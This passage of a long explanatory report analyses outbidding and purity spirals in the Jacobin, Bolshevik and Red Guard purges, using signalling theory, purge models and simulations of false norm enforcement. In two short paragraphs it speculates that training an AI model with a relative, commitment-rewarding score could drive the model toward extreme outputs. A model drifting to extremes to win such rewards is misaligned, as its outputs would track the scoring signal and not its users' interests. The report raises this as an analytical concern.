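# Outbidding and purity spirals in revolutionary factions, and whether AI training could produce something similar

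## What outbidding and purity spirals are

Outbidding is competition for standing in which people take harsher or more extreme positions than their rivals. A purity spiral is a feedback loop in which outbidding and the punishment of moderates keep raising the standard for loyalty. Historians, political scientists and journalists have used the two ideas to explain why the Jacobins in the French Revolution, the Bolsheviks under Stalin, the Red Guards in Mao's China and other revolutionary movements turned on their own members. There are competing explanations, because all of these movements also had enemies, leaders who gave orders, and many sincere believers.

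A vote during the Soviet terror shows the kind of behavior this report tries to explain. On 24 May 1937, Joseph Stalin sent a ballot to the members and candidate members of the Central Committee, the Communist Party's governing body between congresses. *Expel Rudzutak and Tukhachevsky* (1937), in the online archive Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, reproduces the ballot in translation. Stalin accused two of their colleagues, Jan Rudzutak and Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, of conspiracy and of spying for Germany, and proposed to expel them from the party and hand their cases to the NKVD, the political police. Voters needed only to answer yes or no. Iosif Unshlikht wrote that he voted for the motion. Semyon Budennyi, a cavalry commander, wrote, "Unconditionally yes. It's necessary to finish off this scum."

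The two votes counted the same, but anyone who read the ballots could draw conclusions about Budennyi from the words he added. His note was therefore a signal of commitment, a visible act or statement from which others infer how devoted someone is. It was also outbidding if he meant to look more devoted than the others, but we can't tell that from the note. He may have believed the charge, disliked Tukhachevsky, or feared for his own life.

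Another episode from the same purge is just as hard to interpret. General Iona Yakir, one of Tukhachevsky's co-defendants, wrote an appeal full of love for the party and its leader. According to Warfare History Network, a popular history magazine, Stalin wrote "Swine and prostitute" on it. Kliment Voroshilov called this a perfectly precise definition, and Vyacheslav Molotov agreed entirely. Lazar Kaganovich, until then Yakir's close friend, went furthest and demanded the death penalty. Kaganovich plausibly had the most to prove, which fits outbidding, but Stalin had written first and the others were following his lead.

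### Where the terms come from

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790, included in *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2*), the British politician Edmund Burke complained that the leaders of the French National Assembly had become "bidders at an auction of popularity". If one of them proposed a limited and carefully qualified scheme of liberty, he wrote, competitors would at once offer something more splendid. People would begin to doubt his fidelity to the cause, and they would call moderation cowardice and compromise treason. To keep enough credit to restrain the others later, he would promote doctrines that would defeat any sober purpose he had. Burke opposed the Revolution, and he was writing about constitution-making some three years before the Terror. But later versions of the idea often leave out his point that the person who escalates is a moderate acting for moderate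 reasons.

French historians call outbidding *surenchère*, literally "a higher bid". In *La politique de la Terreur*, Gueniffey (2000) uses the word for rivalry among revolutionaries, which he considers the real cause of the Terror. He argues that revolutionary politics had grown radical before the war and that this radicalisation produced it, reversing the familiar argument that the war set off the *surenchère*.

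The term "outbidding" first became established in political science through the study of ethnic parties. Alvin Rabushka and Kenneth Shepsle, in *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972), and Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), described elections in which people vote almost entirely for parties of their own ethnic group. A party in such an election has little to gain by courting other groups' voters, and the main threat to it is a rival from its own group that can accuse it of selling out. This threat does not always push parties to extremes. Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary (2009), in *Extremist outbidding in ethnic party systems is not inevitable*, use the case of Northern Ireland to argue that power-sharing institutions can reward a party for firmly defending its community's identity while becoming more pragmatic about dividing resources.

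In 2004, Mia Bloom applied the idea to armed groups, proposing that Palestinian factions attacked Israeli targets partly to gain prestige at home. Jaeger, Klor and colleagues tested this in *Can Militants Use Violence to Win Public Support?* (2010). They matched 15 opinion polls from 2001 to 2006, with 17,406 responses in total, to the number of Israeli deaths each faction had caused in the three months before each poll. Support for Hamas and for Fatah, the two largest factions, rose after their own attacks, but the effect was small and statistically significant only for Hamas. Neither took supporters from the other. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, lost support after its attacks. Polls of this kind cannot establish why the factions attacked, only how their support changed afterward.

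The term "purity spiral" is much newer. The Wikipedia entry *Purity spiral* credits it to *The Rise of Victimhood Culture* by the sociologists Bradley Campbell and Jason Manning, who used it to describe infighting among activists. The British journalist Gavin Haynes (2020) popularized it with a BBC radio documentary and an accompanying essay, in which he also used the phrase "moral outbidding".

### Haynes's two conditions

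By Haynes's definition, a purity spiral begins when a community fixes on a single value that has no upper limit and no single agreed interpretation.

Without an upper limit, nobody can ever have done enough, so members can always outbid one another. And if there is no agreed interpretation, nobody can rule that a stricter reading is mistaken, so any member can announce one and challenge the rest to meet it. A club that asks its members to be true revolutionaries may well satisfy both conditions, while one that asks them to pay a fixed fee by Friday satisfies neither. Haynes adds that purity is relative, a game of "purer-than-thou". Members face a moving standard, a test of loyalty that compares them with each other and rises as they do more to meet it.

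Haynes's main example is a quarrel among knitters on Instagram. Nathan Taylor had started a hashtag to encourage diversity in the craft. Over some months the participants' list of offences grew. In January 2019 Maria Tusken, who dyed wool for a living, said she was taking a break from the site because of online bullying, and a wave of denunciation followed. By then, he writes, staying out of it was no longer enough. The campaigners eventually turned on Taylor himself, after he published a poem asking everyone to calm down.

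This is thin evidence for a general theory. Haynes plainly sided with the accused, and none of the more than 20 leading campaigners he approached would speak to him. The stakes were sales and reputations. His conditions are still useful because one can check whether they are present in a particular case.

Redfern and Whatmore (2020), in *Should you be Afraid of your Inner Puritan?*, apply the phrase more broadly, to the English Puritans of the seventeenth century, whose "saints" competed to show their godliness, and to revolutionary France. They also cite David Hume, who compared such episodes to a storm that blows itself out, after which the fanatics become moderate. The shared name suggests a resemblance between a knitting quarrel and the Terror, but it does not establish that they had the same cause.

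### Rivalry between organisations and rivalry inside one

Much of the research on outbidding concerns separate organisations that compete for the same public, whereas revolutionary purges involve rivalry among people on the same side. In *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2008) list these two kinds of rivalry separately among twelve routes to political violence.

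They cite the Armenian Secret Army for the Liberation of Armenia as an example of competition between organisations. It won support in the Armenian diaspora by attacking Turkish targets while older organisations only talked of retribution, and one of these then set up its own armed group. Their example of competition within a group is the Weather Underground, an American anti-war group of the 1970s. Its members competed to be the "most radical" and judged everything by political standards, including who slept with whom. A much deadlier case is the Japanese United Red Army, 14 of whose members were found dead in a group hideout in 1972.

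The distinction matters because different people judge the competitors in each case. An armed group that competes for public sympathy can lose it by going too far. When the Irish Republican Army attacked targets that its own sympathisers would not accept, it apologised and, for a time, chose its targets more narrowly. A closed group may have no such outside public. Instead, a leader or fellow members who are also competing judge each member's devotion, and they can expel or kill anyone who falls short. Accusations of betrayal occur in both settings. Gianluca De Fazio describes political outbidding as a process in which the more radical factions make extreme claims and accuse others of treachery.

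It is less clear how much weight rivalry inside a group deserves as a separate cause. Moskalenko and McCauley's revised list, summarised in *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026), keeps competition with the state and with other militant groups but no longer lists competition within the group separately. They may have folded it into the tendency of like-minded people to grow more extreme together, since in 2008 they already explained that tendency partly by a contest for status.

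### Three factions

The Jacobins were members of a political club that deputies to the French National Assembly founded in 1789. The club took its name from the former convent in Paris where it met, and clubs across the country affiliated with it. Between 1791 and 1794 it shed one group of moderates after another, until its best-known leader, Maximilien Robespierre, fell from power on 27 July 1794. Members debated one another's loyalty before a public gallery and could vote to expel those they judged disloyal. From 1793 the Revolutionary Tribunal, a political court, could sentence people accused of disloyalty to death. Historians do not agree that "the Terror" was a single event. *Actualité de la Terreur* (Simonin, 2022) reports the view that Robespierre's enemies invented the idea of "the Terror" after his fall to discredit everything he had done.

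The Bolsheviks began in 1903 as one wing of Russia's Marxist party. They seized power in 1917 and soon allowed no other party to exist. By the terror of 1937-1938, Stalin had no serious rival left. The Central Committee still formally decided who belonged to it. According to the record of its June 1937 meeting in the Stalin Digital Archive, Stalin announced that two members and a candidate member were already under arrest, voices from the floor called out "Correct", and the chairman declared their removal adopted. This case fits Haynes's second condition poorly because one man could say what loyalty meant, although officials still had to guess what he would want next.

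The Red Guards were school and university students who formed their first groups in the spring of 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against old customs and supposed enemies in his own party. Mao endorsed them that summer, and their attack on the "four olds" of traditional culture began in August (Haynes dates it to 1967). He broke them up in 1968. All the groups claimed to be loyal to Mao, but he did not run them from day to day, and rival groups could each claim to be his truest followers. Of the three factions, the Red Guards come closest to Haynes's second condition. Their rivalry is also hard to classify as either of the two kinds, because they were separate organisations within one movement, appealing to the same leader.

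### Rival explanations

Gueniffey (2003) lists three possible explanations for the Terror in the subtitle of *La Terreur*: exceptional circumstances, ideology and revolutionary dynamics. Outbidding is a form of revolutionary dynamics. Four other explanations compete with outbidding, and a purge may well have had several causes at once.

Outside threat is the oldest of these explanations. It holds that people facing invasion or civil war grow harsher because they are in danger. The historian Annie Jourdan reads the French Revolution as a civil war, according to a review of her book in La Vie des idées (2019). She argues that all sides used terror, as did other revolutions of the period, including the American one. In her account, the weakness of the French state from 1789 let grievances and the urge to punish grow out of control. The threat need not be real to have this effect. *Subversion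 in the Red Army and the Military Purge of 1937-38* (Whitewood, 2015) traces Stalin's purge of his officers to a long-standing belief that the army was open to subversion. If danger was the cause, harshness should rise and fall with the danger or the fear of it. Chronology can therefore partly test the disagreement between Gueniffey and Jourdan.

In outbidding, people can go further than anyone asked them to, as Budennyi did in writing. If they were only following orders from above, their harsh acts would come after instructions, stay roughly within them and stop when the leader called a halt.

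Sincere belief is harder to distinguish from display, because a believer and a careerist may write the same words on a ballot. The best evidence is what people did when they had no audience. Someone who was as harsh in a private diary as in public speeches was probably not performing.

The last rival explanation is fear of losing. Once people have taken a side and made enemies, they may keep fighting because the winners will punish the losers, even if nobody admires or rewards extremism. From outside, this can look just like a contest of zeal, since both camps grow more violent and neither can stop.

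Developers train AI models partly with a score, called the reward, that determines which outputs a model becomes more likely to produce. If the reward favours signals of commitment, and compares outputs with one another instead of with a fixed standard, training might push a model toward extremes much as a faction pushes its members, even if the model has no desire for status.

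## Models of why contests of commitment escalate

Haynes's two conditions, no upper limit and no agreed interpretation, describe where a purity spiral can start, but they don't explain why people who would each prefer an easier life keep raising the standard for one another. *My tentative best guess on how EAs and Rationalists sometimes turn crazy* (Habryka, 2023) offers a step-by-step answer. Oliver Habryka had worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to help as many people as possible. He wanted to understand why several groups in and around that movement had ended badly, above all FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after its managers misused customers' money.

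His story begins with a fairly normal group that has a demanding standard, such as devotion to God or doing the most good. Members who visibly live up to the standard gain respect, and who belongs depends on a vague consensus about who does so. This is harmless for a while, but trouble starts if members feel insecure about their place or all want a share of something scarce. Each then signals devotion a little harder, often making real personal sacrifices. Members who don't want to keep up leave, which raises the standard for those who stay. They have to signal harder still, and the beliefs they profess grow more extreme.

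In Habryka's account, members escalate because they want to fit in, the same motive that he thinks keeps most people conventional. They don't have to agree with the group's standard. A nervous member goes by what everyone else seems to think the standard is, so it is safest to do things that look vaguely like devotion, whether or not they make sense on reflection. Habryka predicts that the most insecure members will go furthest. He believes the history of cults supports this, but he gives no data.

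Habryka also gives the whole hypothesis at most a 50% chance of explaining his cases, though it remains his leading guess. One reader preferred a simpler explanation, in which an unethical or unwell leader takes over a small group whose members depend on it for housing or income. Habryka replied that FTX "just wasn't that much of a cult". Explanations of revolutionary purges differ in a similar way, with some emphasizing orders from above and others rivalry among members.

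### What the departure of moderates can do

Habryka took one step of his loop from *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, an essay by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). In physics, evaporative cooling means cooling a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape. Each escaping atom carries off more than its share of the energy, so the average energy of the rest falls. Yudkowsky suggested that something similar happens when a group suffers a shock such as a failed prophecy or a scandal. The sceptics leave first, so the remaining group is more fanatical on average, even if no individual has changed.

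His evidence was a handful of anecdotes. He described a mailing list on which a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting, and the discussion moved to the left. He also relied on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists, which reported that a group expecting flying saucers to rescue it from a flood kept its faith when neither came. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) used newly unsealed archives to show that this was false. The leader recanted, the group dissolved, and its members had been seeking converts well before the prophecy failed. Evaporative cooling can still happen, but without one of the best-known cases, it is less clear how often groups grow stronger after a shock.

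Expelling the least committed members raises a group's average commitment, but it cannot by itself push anyone beyond the level of the most committed original member. Suppose that ten members have levels of commitment from 1 to 10, and that the group expels the two least committed members in each round. The average rises from 5.5 to 6.5, 7.5, 8.5 and finally 9.5, when only two people are left. Nobody in the group has ever exceeded 10, the highest level at the start.

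When a faction loses its more moderate members, its average position becomes more extreme even if nobody who stays has changed. This is a selection effect, and each departure shrinks the faction. Departures alone can't make a faction more extreme than its most radical founder, though recruiting more extreme outsiders could. If a faction without such recruits ends up demanding things that its most radical founder would once have refused, the people who stayed must have changed their behavior. Curated retraining, in which developers repeatedly train an AI model on those of its own outputs that a judge preferred, raises a similar question about how far selection alone can shift behavior.

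Yudkowsky, too, wrote that moderates restrain a group, and that once they are gone, the remaining members hear arguments from only one side and may each become more fanatical. He also warned that if a group expels its outliers, its position shifts and someone else becomes the oddball.

### What happens when everyone tries to beat the average

Now suppose that nobody leaves. The same ten people begin with an average display of 5.5, and in each round everyone aims 5 points above the last average. The average rises to 10.5, then 15.5, then 20.5. It passes the most committed founder's starting level of 10 in the first round, and after *n* rounds it is 5.5 + 5*n*, which grows without limit. These numbers measure only what people show, and their private commitment could still range from 1 to 10.

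This is an incentive effect, in which the remaining members change their behavior because of what the group rewards or punishes. It depends on the standard moving. If the pass mark is fixed regardless of what others do, the same people soon stop escalating. For example, if 15 points are enough and nobody gains from a sixteenth, the average goes to 10.5, then to 15, and stays there.

Gueniffey's theory of revolution, in which rivals keep outbidding each other, is closer to this example than to the expulsions. But the example assumes that people will accept any loss to stay ahead, which is what most needs explaining.

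### Why commitment has to be costly to show

Economists have a theory of when people will pay to send a signal. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers employers who cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see the applicant's education. If education is easier for able people, it can reveal ability even when it has taught them nothing useful. In *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, a later statement of the theory, a year of education costs one group *c*₁ and the other a lower amount, *c*₂. Employers learn from the signal because the group with the lower cost can afford more education.

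The same reasoning applies to loyalty. Suppose each unit of sacrifice is a burden of 1 to a devoted member and 2 to a half-hearted one, and both value a reputation for loyalty at 10. The half-hearted member will sacrifice at most 5 units and the devoted member up to 10, so a group that demands 6 units will keep its devoted members and lose the half-hearted ones.

Nothing in this arithmetic pushes the demand above 6, so costly signalling by itself predicts that the demand will settle at a burdensome level, not spiral. But suppose the group starts to imprison people it doubts, and a reputation for loyalty is now worth 100. Half-hearted members will now meet any demand up to 50, so only a demand above 50 can separate them from the devoted. A group that punishes disloyalty more severely makes its old test useless, and it must either demand more or accept more pretenders. This is one reason punishment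 and escalation might reinforce each other.

The contest can also be wasteful. In his lecture notes *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* (2016), the economist David Autor draws from Spence the lesson that people may spend more on revealing information than the information is worth to society.

The best-developed application to committed groups concerns strict churches. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, argued that rational people may do better in a group that demands strange sacrifices of them. Iannaccone and Berman explain in *Religious extremism* that a congregation depends on its members' efforts, so it suffers from free riders, who enjoy the company and the help but contribute little. Odd clothing, dietary rules and bans on worldly pleasures keep free riders away. These rules also make life outside the group less attractive, so those who join take part more.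 For example, people whose church forbids dancing, films and drinking may be more likely to attend its social events. Strict churches suit people with poor prospects elsewhere, who have less to give up.

Strict churches can last for generations without a runaway contest, which is evidence that demands for sacrifice do not automatically escalate. But Iannaccone and Berman also describe a case in which demands rose. Over three decades, the Israeli government and Jews abroad gave more and more support to ultra-Orthodox communities in Israel. The men extended their years of religious study by about a decade, and the women had two more children on average. Iannaccone and Berman argue that the subsidies made membership more valuable, so the community had to ask for more sacrifice to keep free riders out. This matches the arithmetic above, except that the cause is generosity rather than fear.

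### Why harshness toward others is a cheap signal

A monk who fasts to show his commitment goes hungry himself, but when someone shows commitment by demanding that a colleague be shot, the colleague suffers the harm. This makes harshness attractive to people who want to look loyal, including those who are not loyal.

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, explain why punishing others may work as a signal of sincerity, even though Spence's reasoning implies that a signal anyone can send should fail. True believers despise people who conform only to be accepted, so a conformist worries about looking like one. Punishing others seems to go beyond what an opportunist would bother to do. They describe it as "a low-cost way to fake sincerity", and call it false enforcement when the punisher privately rejects the norm being enforced.

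Contests of commitment can escalate without anyone becoming more devoted, because a signal of commitment loses value as more people use it. Once everyone at a meeting has denounced the accused, a member who wants to stand out has to ask for a harsher penalty or name another culprit.

Denunciation can also harm the accuser, however, who may feel guilt or face retaliation from the friends of the accused. When it does, observers learn more about the accuser's commitment. Kaganovich's demand for the death of his friend Yakir was stronger evidence of commitment than the same demand from a stranger would have been.

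### A leader who purges to motivate and to select

In the models so far, members judge one another. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) instead examines what a purge does for a single ruler. The model separates selection effects from incentive effects and shows that, beyond a certain point, a ruler may get more of one and less of the other.

Many officials each work on a separate project. Some officials are congruent, meaning that they share the ruler's aims, and the rest are opportunists or possible opponents. The ruler sees whether each project succeeds, but not which officials are congruent or how hard they work. After seeing the results, the ruler removes some officials and draws replacements from a pool. A removed official loses the privileges of the post and suffers a direct harm, *L*, which represents the violence of the purge and can range from a fine to deportation or worse.

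If the ruler purges only officials who fail, each official chooses this level of effort, which is also the chance that the project succeeds:

effort = *v* + *k*(*V* + *L*)

Here *v* is what success is worth to the official, *k* is the share of failures that the ruler purges, and *V* is the value of keeping the post in the next period. Fear, which enters through *k* and *L*, makes everyone work harder. Congruent officials care more about success, so they try harder and fail less often. Failure is therefore a sign of disloyalty, though an unreliable one.

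Purges and effort reinforce each other. When officials expect the ruler to purge more of those who fail, they all work harder, and the congruent ones increase their effort most because they have most to lose. Congruent officials then make up a smaller share of those who fail, which gives the ruler more reason to purge that group. Officials who foresee this work harder again. Montagnes and Wolton call this the "pool makeup effect". It stops once the ruler purges every official who fails.

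Past this point, more violence still produces more effort but no longer improves the ruler's selection of officials. In their graphs, Montagnes and Wolton assume that a third of officials are congruent, that success is worth 0.25 to them and nothing to opportunists, and that officials enjoy no special privileges. The calculation here uses those values and assumes that the ruler purges every failure. If *L* is zero, opportunists make no effort, so everyone who succeeds is congruent. If *L* is 0.1, the formula implies that 66 percent of those who succeed are congruent. If *L* is 0.5, the figure is 44 percent, not far above the third expected from random selection, because frightened opportunists work nearly as hard as congruent officials. Stalin similarly said that saboteurs "disguise themselves by over-fulfilling the plan".

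If the ruler also has a pool of better replacements, a very violent purge can extend to officials who succeeded, so good results no longer protect them. Effort still rises with violence, but more slowly. Unless the replacements are far better, the officials who serve after such a purge are less congruent on average than they would be after a milder one.

Montagnes and Wolton offer a way to tell a calculated purge from one that is out of control. If purges were out of control, the more violent ones should also remove more people. In their model, the share removed rises with violence at first, then falls because frightened officials fail less often, and may rise again when the ruler begins purging successful officials too. They report that Soviet purges in the 1930s expelled between 5 and 22 percent of party members at a time, and that the less violent Chinese purges of 1947 to 1965 expelled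 between 9 and 23 percent. These figures fit the model, but the comparison is loose because it does not measure violence and because a party expulsion could mean anything from lost privileges to execution.

The model is incomplete as a theory of outbidding because its officials try to meet targets and never compete to be more extreme than their colleagues. The ruler compares successes with failures, but the standard for success does not change. The model therefore shows how a purge from above can increase effort without a contest of zeal, which supports the rival explanation that people were obeying a frightening leader.

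Fear of this kind need not produce zeal, either. In *The Decline of Factions*, Li and Manion (2022) studied political decisions in China and argue that purges reaching far below the top make officials take fewer risks, because nobody knows what is safe. Purges may also fail at selection for a different reason. In *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath model a campaign in which corruption is so easy to detect that every official behaves honestly while it lasts. In their model, a mass purge then always increases the proportion of corrupt officials.

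### How neighbours can enforce a norm that few of them want

Centola and colleagues built a computer simulation of false enforcement to test whether a few fanatics could get a large, unwilling population to enforce the fanatics' norm. The model has 1,000 agents on a grid and no ruler. Almost all the agents privately reject the norm. In the main experiment, only about five are true believers, who always comply. At the start, everyone acts on private belief and nobody punishes anyone.

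Each agent looks at other agents and works out the social pressure, which is the share of them enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing the opposite. A disbeliever also has a strength of conviction, somewhere between 0 and 0.38. The rule for disbelievers has two thresholds:

- They comply with the norm if the pressure exceeds their conviction.
- They also enforce it on others if the pressure exceeds their conviction plus 0.125, the cost of enforcing.

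A disbeliever with eight neighbours and a conviction of 0.2 will comply when two neighbours enforce the norm (2/8 = 0.25) and will join in enforcing it when three do (3/8 = 0.375). True believers instead enforce when enough of the agents they can see are breaking the norm, and they stop when most comply. Disbelievers can likewise push back against the norm when it spreads around them.

In a fully connected population, where every agent sees all the others, the fanatics fail to spread the norm. Five fanatics enforcing it among 1,000 agents produce a pressure of about 0.005. Even a disbeliever with almost no conviction needs more than 0.125 before joining in, so nobody does. If everyone were already enforcing the norm, they would continue, because no agent would want to be the lone deviant. But the population cannot reach that state if agents start by acting on their real beliefs.

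By contrast, the norm can spread across the grid when agents see only their eight nearest neighbours and the believers live close together. If the believers are scattered, a disbeliever sees at most one of them, and a pressure of 1/8 is too low. A disbeliever who borders three adjacent believers faces a pressure of 3/8, which is enough to turn about two-thirds of disbelievers into enforcers. Some resist for a round before they give in. Their enforcement then adds to the pressure on the next ring of neighbours, and the norm spreads outward. Eventually the believers see so much compliance that they stop enforcing, and the disbelievers keep the norm going without them.

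Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem, in which each agent mistakes its neighbourhood for the whole population. Replacing some local ties with random long-distance ones gave agents a more representative view. Cascades weakened once more than about 1 percent of ties were random, and above 10 percent, no cascades occurred. Adding an equally small number of diehard opponents did not stop the norm from spreading.

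In a variant of the model, disbelievers who had enforced the norm for a long time slowly came to believe in it, and the norm then collapsed. Converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped punishing others, and the pressure on everyone else fell. If the model is right, sincere believers should punish less as compliance becomes general, so punishment that continues would suggest that the enforcers are pretending.

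The simulation does not reproduce a whole purity spiral, because its norm never gets stricter and agents can only obey or disobey it. It explains how large numbers of people might come to enforce a demand they dislike, but not what makes the demand stricter. Centola and colleagues know of no field evidence that clearly favours their mechanism over similar ones, and they mention a study that points the other way, Kitts (2003). It found that in five vegetarian housing cooperatives, local ties made members' view of the group more accurate, because members admitted their lapses to close friends. Laboratory experiments have since tested whether people punish others to look sincere.

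### When the models predict no spiral

A fixed standard is the most direct obstacle to escalation. In the second worked example, the display of zeal stops rising at the pass mark, and Montagnes and Wolton's feedback loop ends when there is no one left to purge for failing. A fixed standard prevents endless escalation, but the pass mark can still be cruelly high, and false enforcement can still spread, as it does in the simulation. The standard also has to stay fixed when someone powerful would benefit from moving it.

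Making it easy to leave a group has two opposite effects. More moderates leave, which speeds up evaporative cooling and makes the remaining group more extreme on average. But those who remain have less to fear from losing their place, so they have less reason to keep up with the most zealous. The first example suggests that the harm from departures is limited, while the harm in the second is not, so easy exit should help on balance if the remaining group cannot do much damage to others. By the same reasoning, Habryka advises individuals to belong to more than one social group and to be wary of groups with steep differences in status. Adam Smith, whom Iannaccone and Berman quote against David Hume, made a related argument about churches. He thought religious zeal was dangerous in a society with one sect, or with two or three great ones, but harmless in a society with hundreds, because teachers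 surrounded by adversaries would learn moderation. On this view, more competition can reduce extremism as long as people are free to go elsewhere.

Penalties for overshooting can stop the rise even when the standard moves. Suppose everyone in the second example holds back by 1 point for every 10 points that the last average stands above its starting level of 5.5. The average goes to 10.5, then to 15, and levels off at 55.5, where the penalty cancels the urge to go 5 points higher. With a weaker penalty, the average would still level off, but at a higher point. We would expect officials who can get into trouble for doing too much to be cautious, as Li and Manion describe. If a group punishes leniency and forgives excess, fear of punishment should make its members harsher.

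Finally, false enforcement depends on members not knowing what others privately think. Habryka recommends surveys for this reason, and in the simulation by Centola and colleagues a few long-distance ties also counter false enforcement. A survey can help only if members trust that it is anonymous and many of them reject the norm. In a group of sincere believers, it would show members how much they agree.

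## The Jacobins, 1791-1794

In three years the Jacobin Club lost or drove out its constitutional monarchists, then the Girondins, then the followers of Jacques Hébert and Georges Danton. The Revolutionary Tribunal sent many of them to the guillotine. Gueniffey blames competition among the revolutionaries for the violence, while other historians blame war and revolt. The order of events and counts of who died where and when help somewhat in choosing between these explanations.

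### The race to the most advanced position

In *La politique de la Terreur*, Gueniffey begins with the collapse of authority. In ordinary politics, shared norms limit what people can respectably demand, and institutions settle disputes. A revolution removes both. People then argue endlessly about what the revolution is for, because "the Revolution" is only a vague promise of liberty and happiness. As soon as someone defines it, a rival can offer a definition that goes further.

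In this argument, politicians compete for power. Once the king has lost his authority, they can claim the right to rule only by speaking for the Revolution, and each keeps that claim only until somebody else sounds more revolutionary. Each competitor therefore has to take the most radical position and then keep becoming more radical. Gueniffey writes that in a revolution one is always somebody's moderate. The competition turns violent because politicians prove themselves by attacking the Revolution's enemies, real or supposed.

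His best witness is Adrien Lezay-Marnésia, whom he quotes in both his later articles. Lezay-Marnésia wrote in 1797 that the parties competed for popularity and that persecuting opponents was the surest way to win it. A politician who wanted to be more popular than his rival "had to outdo him in violence". The loser then went further still, because he feared being suspected of complicity. But Lezay-Marnésia was writing after Robespierre's death, when it was useful to blame the Terror on the men who had lost. *Jean-Clément Martin, Les échos de la Terreur*, a review of that historian's work, reports that one of Robespierre's old rivals coined the phrase "system of terror" as a political weapon a month after Robespierre fell.

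Gueniffey accepts that such a race sometimes slows down, but he thinks that nothing restrains it when three conditions hold together:

- The aims of the opposing parties are so incompatible that they rule out compromise.
- The social contract has broken down, so force replaces law among rivals as well as enemies.
- Power has stood vacant for a long time, which gives even marginal groups a chance of seizing it.

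The conditions help Gueniffey explain why the American Revolution had no Terror, as it should have if every revolution has this dynamic. He uses the American case against writers who blame the principles of 1789, since the Americans proclaimed the same principles. But the conditions are hard to measure, and a historian may be tempted to find them only where a revolution ended in a massacre. Jourdan (2013), in *Les discours de la terreur à l'époque révolutionnaire (1776–1798)*, also finds a contradiction in Gueniffey's account, which treats terror both as inseparable from any revolution and as something built into the French one from 1789.

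He has since softened the theory. In 2000 he wrote that neither outside opposition nor internal obstacles explained the radicalisation of the Revolution, but in 2003 he wrote that these did not explain it *alone*. In the later version, each new stage of the Terror combined popular pressure, real setbacks that spread fear, and politicians who exploited both.

### Cochin, Furet and the selection of members

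An older theory concerns who stayed in the clubs. Augustin Cochin, a historian who died in the First World War, studied the reading societies and Masonic lodges of the decades before 1789 in essays published in 1921 as *Les sociétés de pensée et la démocratie*. Members debated as equals and never had to carry out their decisions, so an opinion succeeded if the other members liked it, whether or not it would work. People with practical experience or interests to defend were at a disadvantage and drifted away, while those at ease with abstract principles stayed. A small inner circle prepared the motions. Cochin thought that nobody had to plan this sorting, and that the Jacobin clubs inherited it.

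François Furet revived Cochin's work in *Penser la Révolution française* (1978). He took from it the idea that Jacobinism was a machine for producing unanimous opinion, and added that after the monarchy collapsed, power went to whoever could convincingly speak for the people. Gueniffey's account of a race builds on this. But Furet did not think the Terror was inevitable. He later wrote, in a passage Gueniffey quotes, that the exceptional circumstances of 1793 had inflamed ideas and passions that were already hard to reconcile with political liberty.

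Cochin describes a selection effect and Gueniffey an incentive effect. Selection alone cannot explain why a Jacobin who stayed to the end changed his views, as Robespierre did. In May 1791 he asked the Assembly to abolish the death penalty, but in December 1792 he demanded the king's death without a trial. The war could have caused this change as easily as political competition.

Gueniffey also differs from Furet in giving ideology very little weight. He argues that the Jacobins had no party discipline and no settled doctrine. In 1794, while the government was sending "enemies of the people" to sham trials, the Convention was still writing laws for the ordinary courts based on the principles of 1789.

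### What the first Assembly rewarded

Gueniffey's theory requires that going further than others should pay. One study has measured something close to this in the Revolution's first parliament. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, which the journal *PNAS* published in 2018, analysed 44,913 speeches from July 1789 to September 1791. A computer model described each speech as a mixture of 100 topics, which it had inferred from words that tend to occur together. The researchers then calculated how surprising each speech was to someone who knew only an earlier or a later one:

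surprise = Σ *s*ᵢ log₂(*s*ᵢ / *r*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in the speech, and *r*ᵢ is its share in the other speech. If one deputy devotes three-quarters of a speech to taxes and a quarter to the Church, and the next deputy reverses the proportions, the second speech has a surprise of about 0.79. A speech's *novelty* is its average surprise relative to a run of speeches before it, and its *transience* is its average surprise relative to a run of speeches after it. Novelty minus transience is *resonance*, which is high when a speech differs from earlier ones and later speakers take up its subject. In the example, the second speech has a resonance of about 0.79 if a third deputy keeps its mixture of topics, and zero if the third returns to the first deputy's mixture.

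More novel speeches tended to have more resonance, and this effect lasted up to about a hundred speeches, or roughly a day. Robespierre and his ally Jérôme Pétion scored above average on both novelty and resonance. Leading conservatives such as the abbé Maury scored far below average on novelty but still influenced what followed. On average, right-wing speakers had about as much resonance (0.03 standard deviations above the mean) as left-wing ones (0.02 above).

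So the Assembly rewarded deputies who changed the subject, but it gave the left as a whole no advantage in influence. The method also does not measure harshness. A speech on canal tolls could be more novel than a demand for executions, and the data end almost two years before the Terror. Barron and colleagues also found that from about the end of October 1790 the Assembly increasingly accepted committee proposals with little debate. Committees met in private, so some power was moving away from the public debates, where a harsh speech could win applause from the galleries.

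### From the Feuillant split to the fall of the Girondins

In June 1791 Louis XVI tried to flee the country, and local people stopped him at Varennes. Radicals in Paris called for a republic, and the Jacobins helped to draft a petition for replacing the king. On 16 July nearly all the deputies in the club left to found a rival club, the Feuillants. The next day the National Guard fired on a crowd that had come to sign a republican petition. The radicals had bid for support, mainly from the Paris clubs and crowds, by making the harsher demand. At first this hurt them, since several of their leaders had to flee or hide. But most provincial clubs eventually sided with the Jacobins, and the Feuillants were finished within about a year.

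The walkout made the club more radical even if nobody in it changed his mind, as evaporative cooling would predict. Antoine Barnave, who led it, had shocked moderates in July 1789 by asking whether the blood of two lynched officials was "so pure", but two years later he was among the moderates himself. According to Gueniffey's *A History of Violence in the French Revolution* (2018), Barnave admitted shortly before his execution that moderates had never had the least influence on events.

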